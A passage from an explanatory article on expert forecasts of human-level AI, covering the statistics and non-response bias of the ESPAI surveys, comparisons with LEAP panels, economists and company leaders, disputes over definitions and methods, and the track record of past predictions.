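The code may prove more useful than the new headline. The original analysis required running a set of notebooks by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski rewrote it as a tested, open-source program that includes the survey data, so anyone who disagrees with one of his choices can change it and see how the results change. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts' announcement of his report, recommends the report to anyone interested in the trade-offs of collecting and presenting expert estimates. AI Impacts planned to use the program for later rounds, but it does not seem to have adopted the single headline, since Portfolio still gives separate HLMI and FAOL dates for the 2024 round.

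### What the confidence interval measures

The published curves have a narrow band around them, labeled "95% confidence interval". This doesn't mean that the experts are 95% sure the truth lies inside the band, or that 95% of them gave answers inside it.

The band comes from a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws 1,714 people at random from the 1,714 respondents, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It averages their curves, then repeats the process many times. The band contains the middle 95% of these averages, so it reflects only chance variation in which researchers answered.

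This variation is small in a large survey, even when people disagree widely. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 points. With 1,714 respondents, the standard error is at most 50/√1,714, or 1.2 points, and the band extends at most about 2.4 points either way. The HLMI curve climbs by more than a point a year around 2047, so 2.4 points there corresponds to roughly two years at most.

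If a survey had 2,500 respondents, made up of 500 copies of each invented respondent from the earlier example, the average would still reach one half after about 65 years, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61 to 69 years. Yet no respondent's median would fall in that interval, because the medians would still be 10, 40, 50, 300 and 400 years.

According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. He tried several narrower ranges and chose the middle half because anything wider was uninformative.

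The interval accounts for neither the effects of wording nor the possibility that the group as a whole is wrong. If most researchers underestimate how quickly AI will improve, or share a mistaken idea of what the last unsolved problems are, a second sample from the same field will repeat the error. Asking four times as many people halves the width of the interval but leaves it around the same wrong date. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as "rough estimates", which are much less precise than an interval of two years on either side would suggest.

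## Who answers, and how much do the missing people matter?

In October 2023, about 85% of the researchers invited to ESPAI did not answer. If they expect HLMI earlier or later than those who answered, the published date has a non-response bias that the confidence interval does not account for.

### How AI Impacts recruits

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues took about 21,800 names from 2022 papers at the six venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. 1,607 of the addresses did not work. They received 2,778 responses from the other 18,459, a rate of 15%. Each author received a private link, which made it harder for enthusiasts to pass the survey on to like-minded friends.

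The team announced the survey in advance, then sent an invitation and at least four reminders. The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's opinions would have less influence on whether they took part. To test whether payment raised the response rate, the team first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone $50 or an equal donation to charity.

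According to Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. The team removed 472 of those answers, nearly a quarter, because they came from people it had invited by mistake and the survey was meant to represent authors at the six venues. Some of the people who did not reply had presumably also been invited by mistake, so the response rate among eligible authors is uncertain. It was at least 8%, since 1,580 eligible people answered.

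The response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Low rates are common in large surveys. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton, who found a median rate of 26% but expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

### The worst case

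Suppose a fraction r of the researchers answer, and a share p of them name a year before some date. Among those who don't answer, an unknown share n would have done so. The share among all researchers is then

q = r × p + (1 − r) × n

If 15% of the people invited respond, and half of them name a year before the date, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the others would have named such a year, to 92.5%, if all of them would have. With the same answers and the 2024 response rate of 10%, the range is 5% to 95%, so we can learn very little about the true share from the response rate and the answers alone.

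The same formula gives the size of the error:

p − q = (1 − r) × (p − n)

At a response rate of 15%, 85% of any difference between the answers of respondents and non-respondents becomes error in the result. At 10% it is 90%, and at 21% it is 79%. The fall in response rates since 2016 has made the survey only slightly more vulnerable to this error, whose size depends mostly on how different the missing people's answers would have been.

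The formula also works for average probabilities. If the respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and the non-respondents would have given 40%, the average for the whole field would be 41.5%. If the gap stayed the same in later years, the combined curve would reach 50% roughly a decade after 2047. A moderate difference of opinion would therefore shift the date by more than the survey's confidence interval, but by less than the difference between the HLMI and FAOL questions.

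### Did people leave when they saw the questions?

Bias can also arise after people start a survey, if those with certain views quit or skip questions. This could have had only a small effect in 2023, because 95% of respondents finished the survey and an average of 96% answered each question. Even if everyone who quit or skipped a question would have given the same extreme answer, including them would have moved a 50% share only to about 46% or 54%.

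The 2022 results are less secure because only 73% of respondents finished the survey. If everyone else had quit before the HLMI question, the corresponding range would be 36.5% to 63.5%.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace argues that the low drop-out rate is also evidence about the people who never started. If many researchers avoided the survey because they guessed it would ask about human extinction, others should have left on reaching those questions, and few did. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, since people who have already spent time on a survey may put up with questions that would have kept them from starting it. Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

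Hiding the subject of risk from invitees also reduces selection bias more in the answers about risk than in the predicted dates. The invitation still mentions "the future of AI progress", which may interest researchers who expect a lot of progress more than those who expect little.

### How do the non-respondents differ?

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, chosen at random. The table shows how often each group of researchers took part and what the survey found about the dates they forecast for HLMI.

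| Group | Participation in 2023 | Difference in HLMI date |
|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | None reported |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | None reported |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | No significant difference by citation count |
| Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | 11 years earlier |

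A group's absence biases the date only if the group also has different views. Of these four groups, only the researchers from Asia clearly do. Among the people who answered the HLMI question and whose region is known, 39% had been undergraduates in Asia. Dividing by 0.84 to correct for their lower response rate gives 46%. As a rough estimate, multiplying those seven extra points by the 11-year difference in forecasts would move the combined date earlier by less than a year.

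The evidence on senior researchers is weaker. In 2016, the average non-respondent had 4,528 citations and had spent 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for the average respondent. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, although non-respondents had 65% more citations. In both 2016 and 2023, they found no link between respondents' citations or seniority and the dates they predicted for HLMI. But the 2023 test divided respondents into quarters of only 36 to 65 people, so it could have missed a difference of several years.

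Comparisons like these can only detect bias related to public facts about researchers. Two researchers with the same employer, country and number of citations may still disagree about HLMI, and the one who finds the subject silly may be less likely to answer the survey. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in the 2016 paper that they could not rule out this kind of bias.

### Do people with a special interest decide the result?

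Polls at AGI conferences showed that people drawn to general intelligence tend to give earlier dates than their colleagues. ESPAI's forecasts would also skew early if such people were much more likely to accept its invitation. Grace thinks researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI are probably overrepresented, since a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation.

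The respondents who had thought most about when HLMI would arrive made up 7.6% of the 2023 sample, which limits their effect on the results. If half of the full sample had named a year before some date, including everyone in this group, removing the group would lower the share naming an earlier year from 50% to 46%.

A strong interest is a narrow category, however. On a related question, about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal". About four in ten said either that or "a lot", which the questionnaire explained as having thought enough to have their own views. A large minority of respondents therefore already had opinions on the subject, although enthusiasts did not dominate the survey. Nobody knows how common people with such opinions are among the non-respondents.

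AI Impacts checked this more directly by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about these social impacts, since they are unlikely to have taken part because of a strong concern. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

This is good evidence that concerned researchers did not produce the 5% median, but it concerns extinction risk, not dates. A researcher may expect HLMI within ten years and see no danger in it. A sample with too many such optimists would give early dates but not high estimates of risk. Grace and colleagues break down the 2023 HLMI dates by region, time in the field, citation count and publication venue, but not by how much respondents had already thought about the subject. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could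 make that comparison.

Asking people why they decline has produced little so far. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link where they could explain, and twelve did. Two objected to the likely consequences of such research, for example that it would draw attention to long-term risks and away from problems in society today. Explanations that cited a lack of time are harder to interpret, because those people might have found time for a subject they cared about more.

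Grace suggests that paying some people much more than $50 would be a better test. If this persuaded many reluctant researchers to respond and they gave the same dates as everyone else, the remaining non-respondents would probably not differ much either. If the reluctant researchers gave dates ten years later, the published date would be too early.

### Where researchers studied

Even if everyone responded, the result would depend on who counts as part of the field. The largest known difference between groups is from 2016, when researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia predicted HLMI 44 years sooner than those who had been undergraduates in North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the predicted waits were 28 and 76 years. Many of those who had studied in Asia were living elsewhere by then, so the gap is not simply between laboratories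 in Asia and laboratories in North America.

Grace and colleagues checked whether other characteristics could explain the difference between regions. In a statistical model that accounted for gender, citations, seniority and question form, respondents from North America still predicted waits 2.9 times as long as those from Asia, and respondents from Europe 1.7 times as long. By comparison, using the fixed-probabilities form of the question instead of the fixed-years form shortened the predicted wait by 29%.

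The gap between researchers from Asia and North America was much smaller for some jobs. Both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years. For surgeons, researchers from Asia expected this in 31 years and those from North America in 41. The paper does not explain why the size of the gap varied.

Researchers from Asia also gave significantly earlier HLMI dates than those from North America in 2022 and 2023. The 11-year difference in 2023 is not comparable with the earlier 44-year gap, because the 11-year figure compares Asia with all other regions combined, while the 44-year figure compares it with North America, the region with the latest dates. The average forecast wait for HLMI had also nearly halved, from 45 to 24 years. If both groups had shortened their waits in proportion, the 44-year gap would have shrunk to about 23 years.

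The changing mix of regions could explain only a small part of the trend in ESPAI's dates. Among respondents whose region is known, the share from Asia rose from about 33% in 2016 to about 39% in 2023. Even with the full 44-year gap between regions, that six-point rise would account for just two or three of the 14 years by which the HLMI date moved earlier in that period.

Adding four venues in 2023 mattered even less. Authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had published only at the new venues differed by about three months in their HLMI dates and about six years in their FAOL dates. The new venues therefore explain almost none of the fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023.

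### Researchers who no longer publish

Some researchers are missing because they were never invited. ESPAI finds people through their publications, and the companies that build the most advanced systems have been publishing less at the six venues. Portfolio reports that the team behind the 2024 round thinks this probably leaves staff at these companies underrepresented. Reminders and payments can't fix this, and comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect it, because both groups come from the same list of authors.

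The surveys miss industry staff who don't publish, and industry researchers who do publish participate at low rates. Their answers are a poor substitute for those of the missing staff, because "industry" includes everyone from a bank's data scientists to the team training a company's largest model.

Leaving out staff at the leading companies would have little effect on a survey's estimate of average opinion in the field. Suppose that they make up a tenth of all AI researchers, that none of them answered in 2024, and that all are certain HLMI will be feasible by 2042. Including them would raise the average probability for that year from 50% to 55%. But for someone who wants the best-informed forecast, their views could deserve more weight than their share of the field, because they work with unreleased systems. They also have a financial interest in their employers' success, which is a reason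 to be careful with their forecasts.

### A larger survey that did not ask for dates

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) recruited differently. They listed the people who wrote 43,325 AI papers posted on a preprint website, where researchers share work before peer review, and emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. They sent two reminders and offered no payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the final analysis included 4,260 people, 53% more than the 2023 ESPAI.

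AI Impacts gives this survey's response rate as 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures are correct, but the 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, while the 4% includes only those whose answers were analyzed.

| Stage | ESPAI, October 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 18,459 (working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
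| Finished | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Included in the analysis | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI did better at every stage, but by the formula above, 85% of any difference between respondents and non-respondents still carries into its results, compared with 96% at a response rate of 4%. More importantly, AI Impacts paid participants, compared respondents with non-respondents and published the results. O'Donovan and colleagues only assume some self-selection and warn against reading too much into their findings.

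Grace makes two other criticisms in the AI Impacts FAQ, which appeared before the 2026 paper. She says the choice of whom to survey was not transparent, but the paper describes it in detail. She also objects that the team excluded 20% of completed surveys. The paper explains that the analysis required a "yes" on the consent form. The 2024 ESPAI later excluded a larger share of its answers, also for a legitimate reason.

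O'Donovan and colleagues have a more basic objection to ESPAI than how it recruits respondents. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" among them. They also point out that the organization behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk. Their own survey included an open question about what worried people most, and only 3% of the answers named existential risk.

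The complaint about diversity is only partly fair. An unsure respondent can spread the three probabilities over a century, and the published curves of individual respondents clearly show their disagreement. But ESPAI respondents answer questions about events chosen in advance, and an open question can show that most of them would rather talk about something else.

The larger survey can't replace ESPAI as a source of dates. Its closest question was whether AGI is inevitable, with no definition of AGI and no time period, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2300 could both agree. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Because this sample was recruited separately and unpaid, the answers do suggest that belief in eventual AGI is common in the field and not limited to a few people who answered ESPAI.

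Grace's FAQ also answers the general objection to asking for predictions. She argues that a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about the future. Where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. This is a good reason to ask researchers for dates, but they may lack the knowledge to give accurate ones, even if everyone surveyed responds.

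## How do AI researchers compare with forecasters, economists and company leaders?

AI researchers may have no practice in forecasting and may not know much about the economy. Some newer surveys therefore also question economists, policy specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). Company leaders make forecasts too, mostly in interviews and blog posts.

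### LEAP's forecasts for AGI

LEAP allows the fairest comparison because several groups answer the same questions in the same weeks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Fewer than half are computer scientists or people from the AI industry. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer alongside them.

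The eighth wave of the LEAP survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In LEAP, AGI means a system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all desk work. Assuming the panel does agree, the median years were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

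Multiplying the two answers, as in the first section's example, gives the experts an overall chance of 80% × 50%, or 40%, by 2050. The institute also published the experts' 25% and 75% years, which allow the same calculation:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall median date is about 2057. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (80% × 62.5% = 50%), which is halfway between their figures for 2050 and 2065. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is 40% (80% × 50%).

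These products are approximate, because the median of one list multiplied by the median of another need not equal the median of the products. Suppose there were only three panelists:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 80% | 32% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns, 80% and 50%, gives 40%, but the median of the last column is 32%. This shortcut fails here because A is the most certain that AGI will come but also expects it latest. If the people who are most certain also expect it soonest, the shortcut gives exactly the right answer. That pattern seems more natural, so the error is probably small.

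ESPAI's aggregate forecast from December 2024 gives a 50% chance of general-purpose AI by 2042, while LEAP's experts gave only about 25%, interpolating from the first table. This doesn't prove that LEAP's experts are more skeptical than published AI researchers, because LEAP defines AGI differently and also requires a majority of the panel to agree that it has been achieved. ESPAI averages everyone's probabilities, while LEAP takes medians, and ESPAI's respondents assume that nothing disrupts science.

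The institute's next two waves covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports wave 9, on risks, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports wave 10, on benefits.

### Are superforecasters more skeptical than AI experts?

In 2022, superforecasters gave much lower odds than experts on at least one question about AI. Both groups took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute to forecast catastrophic risks and related developments. It had 80 experts, 89 superforecasters and 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Participants discussed their forecasts in four stages and could earn rewards for both accuracy and persuasive reasoning, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would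 reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%.

By spring 2026, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts on two of LEAP's main questions. One was the AGI question. The other was when an AI system would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, based on a measure developed by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. On this second question, the median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

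Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than experts. In summer 2025 and again in wave 8, panelists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17.

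### What do economists expect by 2030?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about AI progress over a much shorter period. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed economists, AI industry and policy professionals, superforecasters and the public. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, and gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match for actual progress. An ability counted only if the system was as cheap and reliable as a human. The table shows the average answers.

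| Scenario for 2030 | Example | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all such jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

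The economists were not unusually skeptical. They gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, a little less than AI researchers gave HLMI, which is a somewhat stricter target. Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 ESPAI puts the chance of HLMI by 2031 at 20%.

The superforecasters were the most cautious group in this survey, but a few months later they gave earlier AGI dates than LEAP's experts. This may be because the surveys were months apart or because they asked different questions. The rapid scenario includes robots that can help in any home or factory, while LEAP's definition of AGI does not require a physical body.

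Opinions varied much more within each group than between groups, so you can infer little about how fast someone expects AI to improve from the fact that they are an economist. For the slow scenario, the middle half of the AI professionals gave answers from 16.5% to 60%.

The groups differed more about AI's economic effects than about its progress. If the rapid scenario comes true, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI professional expects 5.3%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues calculated that most of the disagreement about the economy in 2050 came from different views of AI's effects rather than its progress. An economist who dismisses talk of an AI revolution may therefore still expect capable AI.

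The sample is a serious weakness. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (3%) completed the survey, far below ESPAI's response rate. They took eight hours on average and were paid $100 an hour. The final sample had only 69 economists and 52 AI professionals. The team gave some economists' answers more weight to make up for the shortage of senior and non-European respondents, which hardly changed the results. But weighting cannot correct for any difference in opinion between experts who would spend eight hours on a survey and those who would not. The 38 superforecasters were recruited through the institute's existing contacts, so they are probably not independent of those on LEAP, which the same institute runs.

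The scenarios also have a weakness, because someone who expects AI to stall has to choose "slow", which already includes robots that unload dishwashers in some homes. LEAP used similar descriptions in 2025, and critics objected that even the slowest scenario was ambitious. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* compares that scenario's household robots with a forecast on the website Metaculus. The median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, well after 2030, even though Metaculus users have a reputation for expecting fast progress.

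The error in that post's title concerns how the institute reported the answers. LEAP had asked experts what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, and on average they expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability, then corrected the wording after the criticism. An expected share of panelists is different from a probability because a person who is certain that AI will end up exactly halfway between "slow" and "moderate" may expect the panel to split evenly, and would then answer 50% for both. The economists' 14% is a probability, so it is not comparable with LEAP's 23%.

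Some groups outside AI research expect AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts do. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Security and Technology reports that most people it surveyed in 2026 expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years.

### What do company leaders say, and why?

The best-known forecasts come from people who run AI companies. Barfield, a reporter for the news agency AFP, collected several in March 2025. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had written that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight*, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described superintelligence as "in sight". Karger, Murphy and colleagues write that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts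 "fall far short" of such statements.

Part of this contrast comes from comparing an earliest date, such as "as early as 2026", with the median that surveys usually publish. In October 2023, ESPAI's aggregate forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who held exactly that view could have said that HLMI "could come as early as 2027", and a journalist might then have reported that they disagreed with the experts. Phrases like "in sight" can't be compared with a survey because they contain neither a date nor a probability.

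In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." The AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

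These company leaders all gain if investors and customers believe them. AI companies need money for data centers, and Nvidia sells the chips that go into them. The computer scientist Kristian Kersting told Fortune (2025) that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off." The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims came "with at least one eye on marketing."

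Marketing explains AI companies' enthusiasm more easily than their requests for outside limits. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who wanted governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd". A company that only wanted to sell more AI would have little reason to ask for such restraint. Kersting, however, thinks that warnings can also serve as advertising, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful and that only the company can handle it. His explanation fits general warnings better than requests for rules that would bind the company itself, and it is weakest for employees who resign over the danger, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did that month.

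Company leaders also know things that survey respondents don't, because they see models months before release and can measure how much of their own research AI already does. A METR report on Anthropic from November 2026 suggests that this knowledge matters. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

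The blogger thezvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that several outside forecasters then moved their dates. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. Members of the group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In May, LEAP's experts had given about 20% for a similar target by 2039. They answered before the METR report and might answer differently now, but the AI Futures Project expected AGI early even before the report. This small group's change of mind doesn't show how economists or academic researchers would respond to the same facts. Thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argued that people could have learned most of this from the companies' own statements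 months earlier.

### How much of the spread is real disagreement?

LEAP's panelists all read the same definition, yet their dates are still far apart. Karger, Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in expert forecasts came from people who disagree and how much from each person's own uncertainty. The calculation uses the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's mean forecasts

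Suppose one panelist's forecast is centered on 2035 and another's on 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. The two centers are each 10 years from their mean, 2045, so the variance between people is also 100, and the total variance is 200.

In LEAP's first waves, as in this example, disagreement between panelists and each panelist's own uncertainty made up about equal parts of the variance. If the panelists in the example all agreed but each stayed just as unsure, the standard deviation for when AGI arrives would fall only from about 14 years to 10.

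### Disagreement about what counts

The large gap between people who say AGI exists and people who expect it around 2050 may come largely from their definitions. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, which ran online from 1 to 9 October 2026, used a loose definition. Playtech reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts in many fields, already existed.

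Asking everyone about LEAP's target would remove this kind of disagreement. Huang and Brockman would have to say whether Astra meets that target in every desk job. They might say yes, and outsiders could then test the claim for each occupation.

Nobody can check a forecast without a definition of what it predicts, even after its date has passed. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* and grades his own predictions a year later. In October 2026, the last of his predictions for the coming year was simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) asks in the Korean analysis *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* how Benaich could grade this prediction when he doesn't define AGI.

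### Disagreement about methods

Others roughly agree on the goal but not on how to reach it. In March 2025, AAAI published a report by 24 researchers on the future of AI, which included a survey of 475 people. In that survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). Scaling means training similar systems with more data and computing power.

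The question was about all current approaches, although journalists often describe the result as doubt about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, researchers saw gaps in abilities such as long-term planning, memory, continual learning after training, and reasoning about cause and effect. A system without continual learning may solve a hard problem one day and have to start from nothing the next. The Decoder also reports that about 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would need at least half "symbolic" methods, in which programmers write explicit rules and facts for a program to combine. Stuart Russell, who contributed to the report, complained in a comment quoted by TechSpot that no comparable effort had accompanied the "vast investments in scaling".

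The respondents may be inclined to doubt scaling. van der Weij notes that 67% worked in universities and only 19% in companies, where most of the scaling is done. Academics may judge scaling more soberly because they have no financial stake in it, or they may underrate it because they cannot afford to try it. The survey is also old for this field, and "current approaches" in early 2025 did not include methods added since.

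More importantly, the 76% is not a forecast of when AGI will come, because a researcher can believe that something is missing and still expect somebody to find it next year. In the Cybernews poll of 103 people, 54 (52.4%) said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be. On timing, 68 said AGI existed already or would come within five years. The 54 and the 68 add up to 122, so at least 19 people must be in both groups.

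Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 researchers at random, the 52.4% would have a margin of error of almost ten points, and the 22.3% one of about eight. The larger problem is that a media outlet's poll is unlikely to reach a random sample. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives no response rate, and respondents could qualify by contributing to a preprint, which may not have been peer reviewed. The poll also came a few weeks after Astra's release and Coxon's resignation, which were both in the news. The poll is good evidence that some published researchers think AGI exists, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many do.

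Forecasters also disagree about methods. Some extrapolate measured trends, as in the Direct Approach, a model by the research group Epoch that estimates how much computing power "transformative" AI would need and when developers will have that much. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default settings give a median arrival date of 2036 and a 70% chance of arrival by 2050. Epoch's staff do not treat this as their own forecast, because it assumes that past trends continue and leaves out other considerations. Survey respondents can allow for unexpected obstacles, but they do so by intuition, which is harder to inspect than a formula.

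### Disagreement about speed

Two people who agree on the definition of general-purpose AI and on what is still missing can give dates decades apart if only one of them expects AI to do the remaining research. In September 2026, 22 researchers published a joint paper on this possibility, including the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, they think that within two years AI could do most of the work in complex AI research projects that would take people months.

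If they are right, each remaining step could be shorter than the last because of the feedback loop in the "intelligence explosion" argument, which divided ESPAI's respondents in 2016. Lifland's new date of 2027 seems to rely on this, because a steady doubling of speed would only halve the three or four years he previously expected to wait, giving 2028.

The argument depends on whether some part of research stays slow. Many in the debate say the main thing AI still lacks is "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. Experiments also take time and computing power, even when the idea comes from a machine. If either limits the pace, writing code ten times faster may speed up the whole project very little. For example, if coding and waiting for experiments each take half of a project's time, making coding ten times faster shortens the project by 45%, and even instant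 coding would shorten it by only 50%.

In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers said that AI could already improve itself with little human help, 21.4% expected this within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted a whole LEAP wave to the question, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This dispute, unlike one over the word "AGI", is about something people can measure as it happens, such as how long an AI company takes to complete a research project with and without its own systems.

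## How well have earlier forecasts held up?

Nobody can check the forecast of HLMI by 2042 yet, but people have published dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of those have passed. Forecasts about narrower tasks and benchmarks can be checked much sooner, so there are more to score.

### Dates published since 1950

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organization concerned with advanced AI, collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

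Few of these predictions came with a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range and the median answer if the source was a survey. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, because there were few such cases and they were split about evenly between the two.

Predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was about twenty years away, with 34 of the 95 predictors expecting human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. According to *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier blog post by Armstrong on the same data, twelve predictions were more than 75 years ahead. If the other 83 had been spread evenly over 75 years, about 11 would have fallen in any ten-year span, so the cluster is about three times as large as an even spread would produce.

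One explanation is that when researchers predict general-purpose AI in twenty years, their work sounds relevant and they won't be embarrassed during their current careers if they're wrong. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a forecaster who sincerely thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any year would also predict the same wait in every decade.

By 2012, 15 of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied had failed, most of them made before the slump in AI research known as the "AI winter". The number of years these predictions gave until AI would arrive clustered in the same way as in the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions contained the same errors. Their warning is reasonable, but two people can both say "twenty years" on very different evidence. Armstrong concedes in his post that AI might really be imminent this time.

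The database also makes early opinion look more uniform than it was. It contains no prediction from before the 1990s that put AI more than fifty years away. Early skeptics tended to say that AI was impossible, which gave Armstrong no year to record. Each survey also counted as one prediction, so the database does not individually list the 26 computer scientists who told Michie in 1972 that AI was more than fifty years away.

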